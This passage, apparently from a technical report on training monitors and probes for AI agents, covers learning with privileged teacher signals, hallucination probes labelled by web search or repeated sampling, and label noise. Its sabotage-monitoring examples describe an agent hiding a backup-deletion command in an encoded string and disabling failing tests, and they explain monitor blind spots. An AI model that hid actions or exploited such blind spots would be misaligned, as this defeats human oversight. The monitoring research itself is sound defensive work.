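For this sum to be smaller than the bound for a student trained on labels, the teacher must have a small capacity and approximate the true rule better than the student can, and α must be greater than ½. The sum also includes εₗ, so the student may lose the whole advantage if it can't reproduce the teacher's scores.

The result depends mainly on the condition on α, which the researchers assume rather than prove. They argue that a soft label contains more information than a yes or no because it is a real number. Provodin and colleagues object that the requirement is strong and hard to satisfy in general. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (2023) proves rates of this kind for a finite set of possible inputs, with errors shrinking as 1/√n for hard labels and as 1/n when the student gets the teacher's full probabilities. But the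 teacher in that paper always gives the same probabilities for the same input. A privileged teacher gives different scores to transcripts that look identical to the student, so the student has to average over those scores much as it would average over hard labels.

The advantage of soft labels over hard labels also depends on the number of classes. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) found the two about equally informative when there were many examples and few classes. Soft labels were more informative when there were more classes or fewer labeled examples. A sabotage monitor has only two classes, so the case for soft labels depends on having few labeled examples.

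The requirement that the teacher be simple has also proved more troublesome than the early theory suggested. In 2010, Dmitry Pechyony and Vapnik analysed a method that chooses two rules at once, one that classifies examples from x and another that uses z to mark examples to ignore. The method minimizes the number of examples misclassified or ignored. They measured capacity by VC dimension, the largest number of examples to which a set of rules can give every possible combination of labels. They claimed that the VC dimension of the combined problem is the sum of the dimensions of the two sets of rules.

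Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found a mistake in the proof and built a counterexample. It has three examples, and each pattern below has a 1 for every example that a classifier gets wrong or a rule ignores. The classifiers can produce the patterns 000, 001, 100 and 110, and the ignoring rules can produce 000, 001, 010 and 101. Neither list contains all four combinations for any two of the examples, so each has dimension 1. But "misclassified or ignored" can produce all eight patterns, for example 111 from 110 and 001. The combined dimension is therefore 3, while the 2010 claim gives 2. The same construction works for any d, with two sets of dimension d combining to give dimension 3d.

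Their corrected analysis limits how rich z can be. The method's guarantee can be better than the one for ordinary training only if the ignoring rules have at most about 2.25 times the capacity of the classifiers. Their sufficient condition for an improvement never holds when some classifier already fits the training data perfectly, as a probe with thousands of inputs and few labels often can. These are worst-case results for one algorithm, so they don't show that rich signals fail, but the theory gives no guarantee for a large model fitted to long expert notes. The size of a language model with a fixed prompt doesn't count toward this capacity, because the model isn't fitted to the labelled examples.

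### Four simulated signals

Lopez-Paz and colleagues also simulated four kinds of privileged information. Each simulation has 200 training cases with 50 random features. The teacher and the student are both logistic regressions, the same type of model as a linear probe. The student learns only from the teacher's scores. The table gives average accuracy on 10,000 new cases over 100 runs, along with the share of the gap recovered, which is added here.

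| Privileged information | Teacher | Baseline | Student | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the true boundary | 96% | 88% | 95% | 88% |
| Noise-free inputs | 90% | 68% | 70% | 9% |
| The three relevant features | 98% | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| Three relevant features that differ per case | 96% | 55% | 56% | 2% |

**Distance to the boundary.** The true rule adds up the 50 features with fixed weights and checks whether the total is positive. The researchers added noise to the total before recording the label, which flips about 4% of labels. A hard label shows only which side of the boundary the noisy total fell on. The teacher's score also shows how far the case was from the boundary, without the noise. The student therefore has 200 nearly exact distances from which to find 50 weights, which is close to solving a set of equations. A rough equivalent for sabotage would be an expert's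 grade of how clear-cut each case is.

**Noise-free inputs.** The student sees each feature with random noise added, while the teacher sees the originals. Lopez-Paz and colleagues don't consider the student's two-point gain statistically significant, and explain that the clean features contain no information about the noise. The noise is as large as the signal, so even with perfect weights the noisy total has the wrong sign one time in four. No student could therefore exceed 75% accuracy, which means that at most 7 of the 22 points between baseline and teacher were recoverable. A monitor that reads a badly truncated log is limited in the same way.

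**The three relevant features.** Only three of the 50 features affect the label, and they are the same three in every case. The teacher reads only those, so 200 examples are plenty. Its scores don't vary with the other 47 features, so the student can learn to ignore them. The student could also learn this from labels, but it would need more of them. For a coding agent, z might be a short list of the actions that matter in every session, such as changes to test files.

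**Relevant features that differ per case.** Here the researchers picked three features at random for each case. They note that the resulting rule is not linear in x, so a linear student can't represent it. A more flexible student would hardly have done better, because nothing in x indicates which three features count, and the best possible accuracy without knowing them is about 58%. The researchers compare this z to a box drawn around the object in a photograph. A real photograph is a more favorable case, because the image helps to show where the object is. An expert who highlights different lines in each transcript may likewise be marking something a stronger student could learn to find.

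Provodin and colleagues reran the distance simulation with more data. The student stayed at 95% throughout, while the baseline rose from 87% with 200 cases to 92% with 500, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000. The gain had therefore disappeared by 2,000 cases, or 40 per feature. In the relevant-features simulation, this took about 5,000 cases. They also object that both successful simulations give the teacher almost perfect knowledge of the distance to the boundary, which a real team is unlikely to have. Linear probes can often be trained on tens to hundreds of examples, so the period in which a teacher helps may be short, even for a probe with thousands of inputs.

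### When a teacher removes noise

Soft labels can help with scarce data because they vary less than hard ones. For a calibrated teacher, the variance of the hard labels among examples with the same x splits into two parts:

variance of y = average variance of y once z is known + variance of the teacher's scores

A soft label removes the label variance that remains once z is known and keeps the variance of the teacher's scores. In the cleanup sessions, the hard labels have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The sandbox teacher scores every session 0 or 1, so its scores have the same variance, and on sessions that already have correct labels it only repeats them. With a less decisive signal, the teacher might score a third of the sessions 60% and the rest 15%. The average would still be 30%, but the variance would be 0.045, so the student would learn the same average from targets with about a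 fifth of the noise.

*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes a 2021 analysis in which the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which may not be the most accurate one. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) finds that such teachers also make the student's training less erratic. For a student that sees only x, the ideal target for every cleanup session is 0.3. But a teacher without z can learn that number only from the same few labels the student has, so it faces the same difficulty.

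Yang and colleagues work this trade-off out for a linear model. The label is a number:

y = x·w + z·v + noise

The features in x and z are independent of each other, so z is completely unpredictable from x. The teacher fits a regression on x and z using n labelled cases, then scores those and m unlabelled ones. The student fits a regression of the scores on x. The error is the expected squared distance between the student's weights and the true weights w. With dₓ inputs in x, noise variance σ², and ‖v‖² for the sum of the squared weights on z, the first theorem gives:

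- baseline: error of order dₓ(σ² + ‖v‖²)/n
- distilled student: error of order dₓσ²/n + dₓ‖v‖²/(n + m)

The baseline has to treat the whole effect of z as noise, whereas the teacher can account for it when fitting the labelled cases. The effect becomes noise again when the student learns from the teacher's scores, but it then averages out over all n + m labelled and unlabelled cases. So even a signal that the student could never predict can help, provided many unlabelled examples include z.

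Without unlabelled examples, this benefit disappears. Provodin and colleagues calculated a slight increase in variability for this case, but that came from dropping a term that isn't negligible here, and an exact calculation gives no difference. Least squares leaves the teacher's errors on the labelled cases uncorrelated with every feature in x, so regressing its scores on x gives the same weights as regressing the labels on x. The same is true of logistic regression without regularization at T = 1, for any λ, as long as the classes overlap enough for the fit to exist. If a team fits such a teacher on x and z and has it score only the examples it was fitted on, the student will be the same as the baseline probe. Regularization, cross-fitting or a nonlinear teacher would make the student differ from the baseline, but not necessarily perform better.

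*Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) reports an earlier finding that distillation can't beat direct supervision when examples outnumber parameters, but that a well-chosen teacher can reduce the student's error when there are fewer examples than parameters. A probe with 4,096 inputs and 3,500 reviewed transcripts would have fewer examples than parameters, so a well-chosen teacher could help.

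Yang and colleagues' second theorem covers a teacher that has only some of the features that matter. Call their number d_z, and write R for the variance the teacher still can't explain, which is σ² plus the squared weights of the missing features. With unlimited unlabelled cases, the student's error is

dₓ · R / (n − dₓ − d_z − 1)

Each additional privileged feature reduces R, but it also gives the teacher another weight to estimate from the same labelled cases, which shrinks the denominator. The example below takes its noise and weights from one of the researchers' simulations, with σ² = 225 and ten privileged features weighted 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. It has 10 inputs in x and 40 labelled cases.

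| Privileged features used | Unexplained variance R | Denominator | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 610 | 29 | 210 |
| 3 | 365 | 26 | 140 |
| 5 | 280 | 24 | 117 |
| 7 | 239 | 22 | 109 |
| 8 | 230 | 21 | 110 |
| 10 | 225 | 19 | 118 |

The error is lowest with seven features. Adding a feature helps only if its squared weight is greater than R divided by the current denominator. With seven features in use, that threshold is 239/22, or about 10.9. The eighth feature has a weight of 3, so its squared weight is only 9, and adding it would raise the error. This happens because there are so few labels. With 400 labelled cases, the error would be 6.3 with seven features and 5.9 with all ten, so the team should use them all.

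The researchers saw a similar rise and fall in their search data. As they made an artificial privileged feature more predictive of the label, the student improved at first and then got worse. They attribute the decline to teachers that had begun to predict even the noise in the labels.

Logs from Amazon's search engine provide a test outside the simulations. The student sees a query and a product title and predicts whether the shopper will buy the product. The teacher also sees one thing that is known only afterwards: the product's position on the page, whether the shopper clicked on it, or whether the shopper added it to the cart. Scores cover the first eight places in the ranking and are divided by the baseline's score.

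| Teacher's extra information | Teacher | Student | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 | – |
| Position | 1.182 | 1.078 | 43% |
| Click | 2.121 | 1.082 | 7% |
| Added to cart | 2.292 | 1.073 | 6% |

The add-to-cart teacher was the strongest, but the weaker click teacher produced the better student. Yang and colleagues give no margin of error, and a difference of 0.009 is too small to prove that clicks are the better signal. Clicks more than doubled the teacher's score and position raised it by 18%, yet the click and position teachers' students were almost equally good. About a third of each student's gain also appeared without any privileged information. A student that learned from all three teachers at once scored 1.112, the best result.

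Yang and colleagues explain the add-to-cart result with their second theorem. The theorem fits only loosely, because its error grows with the number of weights the teacher has to estimate, and each of these teachers had only one extra piece of information. A simpler explanation is that once the teacher knows whether a product is in the cart, the query and title probably add little. Most of the variation in its scores then comes from the cart, which the student can't predict.

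Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, distinguish the potential of privileged information from the gain the student realizes, two quantities that differ in the Amazon data. The potential is the difference in error between an idealized learner that never has z and one that still has it in deployment. The realized gain depends on how the team removes z. As long as the student's error lies between those of the two idealized learners, a large potential is necessary for a large gain but doesn't guarantee one. They also propose a way to estimate the potential from training data before fitting a final model. The estimate tracked the gain in tests on two simple types of model, but it hasn't been tested on anything like a language-model monitor.

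### Extra evidence and extra computation

The signals so far differ in how much they tell the teacher and in whether a sufficiently capable student could have worked out the same thing from x. A test run adds evidence, because the transcript may look the same whether or not the code works. A web search also adds evidence if it shows that a court case cited in an answer doesn't exist. A written critique of the same transcript adds only computation, because, given the model that writes it, the critique depends only on the transcript and random sampling.

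Computation can create information that a limited observer can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows this by defining information relative to what such an observer can extract. In classical information theory, which assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, processing x never increases the information it contains about y (the data processing inequality). Suppose an agent hides a command to delete the backups in an encoded string. Decoding the string adds no evidence, since the command was already in the transcript, but a probe that can't decode the string gains nothing from it until something else decodes it. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about summary statistics. A model can compute them from data it already has, yet supplying them can lower the best error that a fixed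 architecture can reach.

The student can't use evidence that x doesn't contain. In the noise-free simulation, this set a ceiling of 75%, however good the student was. Even when x contains everything needed, the student may be too weak to reproduce the result of a computation. A team can tell these failures apart by training a much larger student on the same x and the same targets. If the larger student closes most of the gap, the original student is too weak, and the team could use a bigger monitor or better features. If it doesn't, x probably lacks the evidence, and the team could give the monitor more input, although the larger student may simply need more examples.

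The boundary also depends on what x includes. The text of an answer doesn't show whether a cited court case is real, but the model's activations might, if the model learned about the case in training and its internal state differs when it invents one. A probe could therefore partly recover the result of a web search that a monitor reading only text could not.

The two kinds of help are easy to confuse in experiments. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. During training, the student answered directly while the teacher used the model's written reasoning mode, and some teachers also had a solution. After 100 steps, the student had gained 3.10 percentage points over the original model if its teacher had a polished solution, 1.80 if its teacher had no solution,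 and 1.67 if its teacher had the answer to a different problem. So more than half of the 3.10-point gain occurred even without a solution. The remaining 1.30 points were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for comparing six kinds of solution.

At step 50, a second model, SmolLM3-3B, scored 2.0 points higher when its teacher had complete reasoning traces than when its teacher had none. By step 100, every version had fallen below its starting point, though the one whose teacher had complete traces had lost the least. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning from a teacher in reasoning mode mainly helps the student use abilities it already has.

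The table sorts the signals available for a monitor in the same way. The student in the table is small and reads the transcript or, where noted, the agent's activations.

| Signal | What it adds | Why the student may not learn it | Where it is most promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert verdict after running the code | Evidence | The damage may leave no trace in the transcript | Labelling transcripts that have no label |
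| Sandbox or test run | Evidence | The result may depend on files the transcript never shows | Scoring many transcripts that no expert has read |
| Web search on a factual claim | Evidence | The text may not show whether the claim is true | Probes on activations, if the model knows the fact |
| Later outcome, such as an outage | Evidence | It may depend on events after the session | Correcting labels that were wrong at the time |
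| Severity grade from an expert who reads only the transcript | Computation | The grade may need more reasoning than a probe can do | Small labelled sets with many borderline cases |
| Repeated sampling from the same model | Computation | One pass may not reveal how much the answers vary | Probes on activations, if they reflect the model's uncertainty |
| Written critique of the transcript | Computation | The student may be too weak to follow the argument | Unlabelled transcripts, with a somewhat larger student |
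| Verdict of a larger model on the transcript | Computation | The student may be too weak to copy the judgment | Unlabelled transcripts, since the verdict is cheap to collect |
| Activations, when the monitor reads only text | Computation | A small text model may not be able to reproduce them | Services where the monitor can't access the model's internals |

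## Labels from human review, web search and repeated sampling

A probe trained on labels from a slow check is limited by what the check measures and how often it is right. Research on hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact, includes two examples. One gets its labels from web search, which adds evidence, and the other from repeated sampling, which takes more computation but adds no evidence.

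### Web search

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, set out to flag fabricated names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. Existing fact-checkers split an answer into claims and look for evidence on each one. A single sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches, which is far too slow for live traffic. The researchers ran the searches in advance instead, to label training data:

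1. They collected about 24,000 prompts that invite specific facts, on narrow topics in law, medicine and science, on famous people, on research literature and on landmark court cases.
2. The model under study answered a sample of the prompts at length, with an instruction to give as many names, numbers and dates as possible.
3. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, copied out each name, date, quantity or citation and marked it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information".
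4. The researchers discarded any copied span that did not match the answer word for word, in case the labelling model had invented it.
5. They counted both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, and gave every token (a word or piece of a word) the label of its span. Tokens outside any span counted as harmless.

They labelled entities rather than whole claims because a checker usually rewrites a claim before verifying it, so the claim no longer lines up with the tokens the probe reads. However, entity labels can miss false relations between real things, which account for many errors. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy exists but the election may not have happened. The labelling model sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, though half of all spans were no longer than five tokens.

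Other teams handle the fifth step differently. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) uses a search prompt that marks vague or unverifiable claims as true, in order to collect only clear falsehoods. For a monitor, this rule would miss many invented citations, since a search for a paper that doesn't exist tends to find nothing rather than a refutation. The rule used by Obeso and colleagues has the opposite fault of labeling true but obscure facts as hallucinations.

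### Rewarding one high score per span

An annotated span is often longer than the error in it. If someone was born in 2001, the only wrong token in "born in 2002" may be the final "02". A loss that asks for a high score on every token in the span would train the probe to flag "born" and "in" as well. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two penalties:

L = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ cᵢ · ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ ℓ(yₛ, max pᵢ in span s)

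Here ℓ is the cross-entropy from the earlier loss, pᵢ is the probe's score for token i, and yᵢ and yₛ are the labels of the token and the span. The weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens lie outside the spans. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later only from the highest-scoring token in each span.

Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of a hallucinated date the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The token-by-token penalty, before weighting, is 6.3, nearly all of it from the first three tokens. The span penalty depends only on the highest score, so it is −ln 0.9, or 0.1. If the date were correct, the span penalty would be −ln 0.1, or 2.3. The same loss would also suit a coding agent's transcript in which one command out of hundreds is harmful, provided the label applies to the whole transcript rather than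 to the command.

### How well the search-labelled probes worked

The main results are for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. A linear probe read the activations at a layer 95% of the way through the model. A second version also trained low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights in the layers below the probe. The comparison method, semantic entropy, samples ten continuations and measures how much they differ in meaning.

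| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Caught by the adapter probe at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers, not in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematics, not in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

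The first three columns of figures are AUROC. Semantic entropy is at a disadvantage on the long answers because the researchers cut each answer off just before the entity and sampled continuations, and a model can continue with several different true facts. The TriviaQA scores are inflated because the test set includes only questions on which five sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect, which leaves out the ambiguous cases.

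Adapters change the model as well as the probe. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a penalty on changes to the model's predictions kept its output close to the original. The probe still scored 0.89, compared with 0.85 for a linear probe that leaves the model unchanged.

Using even the better probe to block wrong answers would also lose many correct ones. When the researchers made Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline to answer whenever a token scored above 0.5, its accuracy on the hard factual questions it did answer rose from 28% to 50%. But it attempted only 19% of the questions, down from 76%, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 21% to under 10%.

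Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. On short answers, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers trailed those trained on long ones by about 0.10, and adding more short-answer data did not close the gap. This is inconvenient because short answers are much cheaper to label.

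Transfer between models was better. A probe attached to one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC when tested on another model's answers, although this requires running every answer through a second model. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers as on Mistral's own, so a team may be able to pay for the searches once and reuse the labels when it changes models. The team may also need relatively few labels. Linear probes for three further models scored between 0.82 and 0.85 with only 2,000 labelled answers per model.

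Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, reused the prompts with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the labelling model and Gemma-3-12B as the monitored model. They trained one probe to locate factual claims and another to judge them, and found that using separate probes was critical for reliability. They also trained probes to grade the model's corrections of its own mistakes, and used the grades as rewards in further training. Each correction graded by probes cost about 90 times less than one graded by Gemini with search.

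### What labelling errors do to a probe

Obeso and colleagues tested their labels by rewriting 100 Wikipedia passages to include 904 factual errors. The search pipeline caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Because most entities are sound, these rates would produce many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 entities were false, the pipeline would flag about 81 of them along with 142 of the 900 sound ones, so only 36% of its positive labels would be right.

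A probe can still learn a good ranking from such labels. Write η for the true probability that an entity with activations x is false. If the pipeline's error rates are the same for every x, the probability that it flags the entity is

0.806 · η + 0.158 · (1 − η) = 0.158 + 0.648 · η

This rises steadily with η. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible probe trained on the noisy labels will therefore put entities in the same order as one trained on perfect labels. (A linear probe may not be flexible enough, since its score can't follow this squeezed curve exactly.)

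The probabilities themselves will be wrong. An entity that is certainly sound gets a score of 15.8%, one that is certainly false gets 80.6%, and one with a 10% chance of being false gets 22%. If the error rates are known and constant, the team can correct the score by subtracting 0.158 and dividing the result by 0.648. It can also build the correction into training by comparing the noisy label with 0.158 + 0.648p instead of with the predicted probability p, which lets a linear probe fit the true probability directly.

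Because search labels are noisy, about 4.6 of them provide as much information as one correct label when 10% of entities are false and the activations predict the label only weakly. The ratio is higher when the activations predict the label well.

All of this depends on the error rates being the same for every x. Suppose the pipeline wrongly flags 5% of true claims about well-known entities but 40% of those about obscure ones, because the web has little on them. A claim about a well-known entity with a 30% chance of being false gets flagged 28% of the time, and a claim about an obscure one with a 10% chance gets flagged 44% of the time. However much data it was trained on, the probe would rank the obscure claim as more suspicious, even though it is a third as likely to be false.

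Obeso and colleagues' own results suggest that the constant-error model does not fit their data. They scored the probes against labels from the same search pipeline. If errors are unrelated to x, the AUROC measured against noisy labels is

½ + (a − b) · (A − ½)

where A is the true AUROC, a is the share of positive labels that are right and b is the share of negative labels that are wrong. With 10% of entities false, a is 0.36 and b is 0.025, so a perfect probe would appear to score only 0.67. Whatever the share of false entities, the audit's error rates would not allow a measured score above about 0.82. The actual probes scored 0.87 and 0.90.

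Part of the explanation is that the pipeline never copied out the 175 planted errors it missed, and it correctly labelled all the planted errors it did copy out. Missed errors therefore enter training as unmarked background text, which has a low weight in the loss, and are left out of the test. But even with the 15.8% false alarms alone, a score of 0.90 would require about 40% of the copied entities to be false. This is possible, because the prompts were designed to provoke fabrication. The labels might also be cleaner on real answers than in the audit. Worse, the probe may have partly learned to predict the pipeline's mistakes. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's activations reflect whether it knows an entity, and a probe could use this to predict which facts the search would fail to confirm.

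The researchers also relabelled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, and the measured AUROC rose by only about 0.01. The choice between these two related models therefore makes little difference, but both could make the same mistakes on obscure facts.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of a probe learning to match its particular labeller. The study trained probes on two automatic measures of whether an answer is correct, a small model's score for agreement with a reference answer and a verdict from a language model acting as judge. A test score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means chance. On long answers of a familiar kind, tested against the small model's scores, probes trained on those scores reached 0.39 and probes trained on the judge's verdicts reached −0.08. On short answers the two kinds of probe did about equally well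 (0.69 and 0.66). The judge-trained probes looked much better when they were tested against the judge's own verdicts, so a team that tests a probe only against the labeller used in training would not notice the problem.

### Repeated sampling

Semantic entropy needs no outside evidence. If a model knows the capital of France, it will answer "Paris" every time, and if it doesn't, it may answer Naples, then Rome, then Berlin. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a linear probe to predict this disagreement from a single answer:

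1. The model answers a question once, and the researchers store its activations at one token.
2. It answers the same question ten more times, with random variation.
3. A second model groups the ten answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong in one group.
4. The entropy is −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of answers in each group. Ten matching answers give 0. A split of seven, two and one gives 0.80, and ten different answers give 2.30.
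5. The researchers divide the questions into high and low entropy and train the probe to predict which group a question belongs to from the stored activations.

In use, the probe reads one answer and doesn't need the ten extra samples. It can also use activations from before the model begins to answer, with slightly worse results. The training questions don't need known answers, so a team could use any suitable traffic.

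The probe responds to the model's uncertainty, not just to the wording of the question. Giving Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, although it had never trained on questions with such passages.

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, even during development. Li, Fang and colleagues' *OpenHalDet* (2026) compares 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets and reports that gathering the evidence often accounts for most of the resources a detector uses. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical estimate of semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

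### Disagreement or correctness as the target

Kossen and colleagues compared how well their entropy probe and a probe trained on answer correctness predicted wrong answers. The two were about equal on familiar question sets, with differences between −2.0 and +2.8 AUROC points across models. On question sets that neither had trained on, the entropy probe scored 2.2 to 10.5 points higher. Sampling ten answers at run time still worked better than either probe.

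They offer two explanations. The first is that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so it is easier to read from the model's activations than correctness, which also depends on the outside world and can have noisy labels. In support, they found that probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness on familiar tasks. But probes can also predict a target well for shallow reasons. One of the four question sets contains many yes-or-no questions, which have low entropy because only two answers are possible, and they suspect that some very high scores on that set came from probes recognizing the question type.

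The second explanation is that a correctness probe learns shortcuts specific to its training set, such as a subject on which the model happens to do well. Later work has found plenty of evidence for this weakness:

- *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that correctness probes generally fail on new tasks. When the researchers forced each probe to use few activations, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones.
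- In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), probes on hidden activations fell from 0.87 AUROC on familiar data to 0.62 on new data.
- *U-Space* (2026) fitted five supervised methods on 256 labelled answers each and found that strong results on one benchmark often failed to carry over to another.
- Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the most robust designs fell from 0.63 on familiar data to 0.32 after training on a single dataset from a different task. Simply using the probability the model gave its own answer, with no training at all, scored 0.57.

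These studies show that correctness probes transfer poorly, as the second explanation predicts. They don't establish that entropy probes transfer better, and the evidence for that still comes mainly from the 2024 experiments. The search-labelled probes are an exception, since they transferred well to medicine and mathematics. Their training data covered a thousand narrow topics and came from five models, and this variety may have left fewer shortcuts to learn.

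Newer comparisons on familiar tasks are less favorable to the entropy probe. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson et al., 2026) tested four small models, and *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu et al., 2026) tested seven. The table gives average AUROC for predicting wrong answers.

| Questions | Sampled semantic entropy | Entropy probe | Correctness probe |
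|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, four models | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| Biomedical, four models | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| Medical exams, four models | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |
| Trivia, seven models | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| General knowledge and reasoning, seven models | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.679 |

With sampled entropy as the teacher and the correctness probe as the baseline, the teacher beats the baseline in four rows, but the student beats it only on the biomedical questions, by just 0.002. A team that has correct answers and a familiar task would do better to train on correctness.

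The second of these studies also distilled the full distribution of sampled answers instead of a single disagreement score. Its student predicts a distribution over possible meanings, which can be used to score how well any proposed answer fits the question. On trivia, the student detected wrong answers about as well as its teacher (0.708 against 0.699), but both scored well below the correctness probe.

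Entropy also misses errors that a model repeats consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero, and a better probe can't fix this if it is trained to predict entropy. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues found many such answers from Qwen3-4B. Entropy was zero for both these and the consistent correct answers, but the correctness probe could still tell some of them apart. *HACK* (2025) found confident hallucinations at the usual sampling temperature and more of them at a lower one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that probes trained on correctness separated wrong answers from right ones, while probes trained on entropy failed to. It also notes that the link between entropy and error is especially weak on questions about common misconceptions. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy signal reverses on requests for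 citations, so checking them requires an outside lookup. Citations are among the cases that web search handles best.

On trivia, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues combined the two targets by feeding the scores of both probes into a small classifier, which beat each probe on all four models. On biomedical questions the classifier never beat the better probe, possibly because they fitted it on the same examples as the correctness probe, where that probe's scores are overconfident.

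This blind spot would be more serious for a coding agent. A team could run the agent ten times on the same task and measure how much its actions vary, which might identify tasks where it is guessing. But this would miss an agent that disables a failing test every time, because that action would not vary between runs.

### Human review

Reviewers can judge things that neither search nor sampling covers, such as whether the user would have approved of a deletion. Teams also tend to use reviewers' verdicts as the ground truth for checking other labels, so the reliability of those verdicts matters.

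Obeso and colleagues had a person check 50 randomly chosen entities by web search without seeing the pipeline's labels. The person's labels matched the pipeline's on 84% of them. Because the sample is small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 92%. The figure also doesn't show which label was wrong in the other 16%. If the person and the pipeline erred independently and equally often, each would be wrong about 9% of the time.

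Agreement is also a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the other. If 10% of entities were false, labels with the audit's error rates would be right 84% of the time, while a labeller that marked every entity as supported would be right 90%. A team should therefore report agreement separately for cases the reviewer judged bad and those judged harmless. The team also needs some reviews that start from the full text, because a reviewer who sees only the entities the pipeline extracted can't find the ones it missed.

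In the running example, an expert who spent an hour on each transcript would need almost three years to review 5,000. Having a second expert independently review 500 of them adds 10% to the work and shows how often experts disagree. When they disagree, the share who voted "bad" can serve as a soft label.

Which transcripts the company reviews matters as much as how many. Suppose 1,000 of a day's million transcripts are bad, and 500 of those are in the 1% that an older classifier scores highest. If the company reviews 2,500 transcripts from that 1% and 2,500 from the rest, it should find about 125 bad transcripts in the first group and one in the second. The first group supplies nearly all the positive examples for training, but a probe trained on that group alone would learn only about the kinds of sabotage the older classifier could already detect.

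To make the combined sample represent real traffic, each review from the top group should count for 4 transcripts and each review from the rest for 396. The second group's results are very unstable at that weight, because finding one more bad transcript there would raise the estimated total by 396. Even if the reviewers found none, that group could still contain as many as about 1,200, so human review on this scale can't establish how much sabotage the older classifier misses.

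### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

A small set of human labels can correct a large set of machine labels without any assumption about the machine's errors. Write y for the human label and ỹ for the machine's. The probe minimizes

L = c · [average of ℓ(ỹ, p) over all machine-labelled examples] + [average of ℓ(y, p) − c · ℓ(ỹ, p) over the reviewed examples]

If the team chose the reviewed examples at random, or weights them as above, the two machine-label terms cancel on average. The human labels alone then determine which probe has the lowest expected loss, even if the machine's errors depend on x. The machine labels only reduce noise in the estimate. The constant c sets how heavily to rely on them, and at c = 0 the probe trains on human labels alone. With few reviews and thousands of activations, the correction is noisy, so the probe needs regularization, and the team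 should choose c on held-out human labels.

The same method can estimate how common false entities are, which makes it easy to see how much the machine labels contribute. For example, search could label 100,000 entities, 10% of them false, with the audit's error rates, and people could check 1,000 of them at random.

| Method | Typical error in the estimated 10% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone (c = 0) | 0.95 percentage points |
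| Full correction (c = 1) | 1.21 percentage points |
| Best correction (c = 0.34) | 0.84 percentage points |

Full correction is worse than ignoring the search labels, because these labels are wrong so often that subtracting their errors adds more noise than it removes. With the best value of c, the 100,000 search labels help as much as about 280 extra human labels. If the team could rely on constant error rates, the same search labels would help as much as roughly 22,000 correct ones when training on weakly predictive activations. The team should use the 1,000 human checks to compare the pipeline's error rates on obscure and well-known entities before collecting more labels of either kind.

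## Critiques and written reasoning as training targets

A yes-or-no label leaves out most of what the checker noticed. A strong language model can instead write critiques of thousands of transcripts, each arguing whether the transcript is bad and which actions show it. Some developers also tell the model the correct label before it writes. This guarantees the right verdict, but recent research gives reasons to doubt that teacher models teach better when they know the answer.

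### Imitating the text or keeping the score

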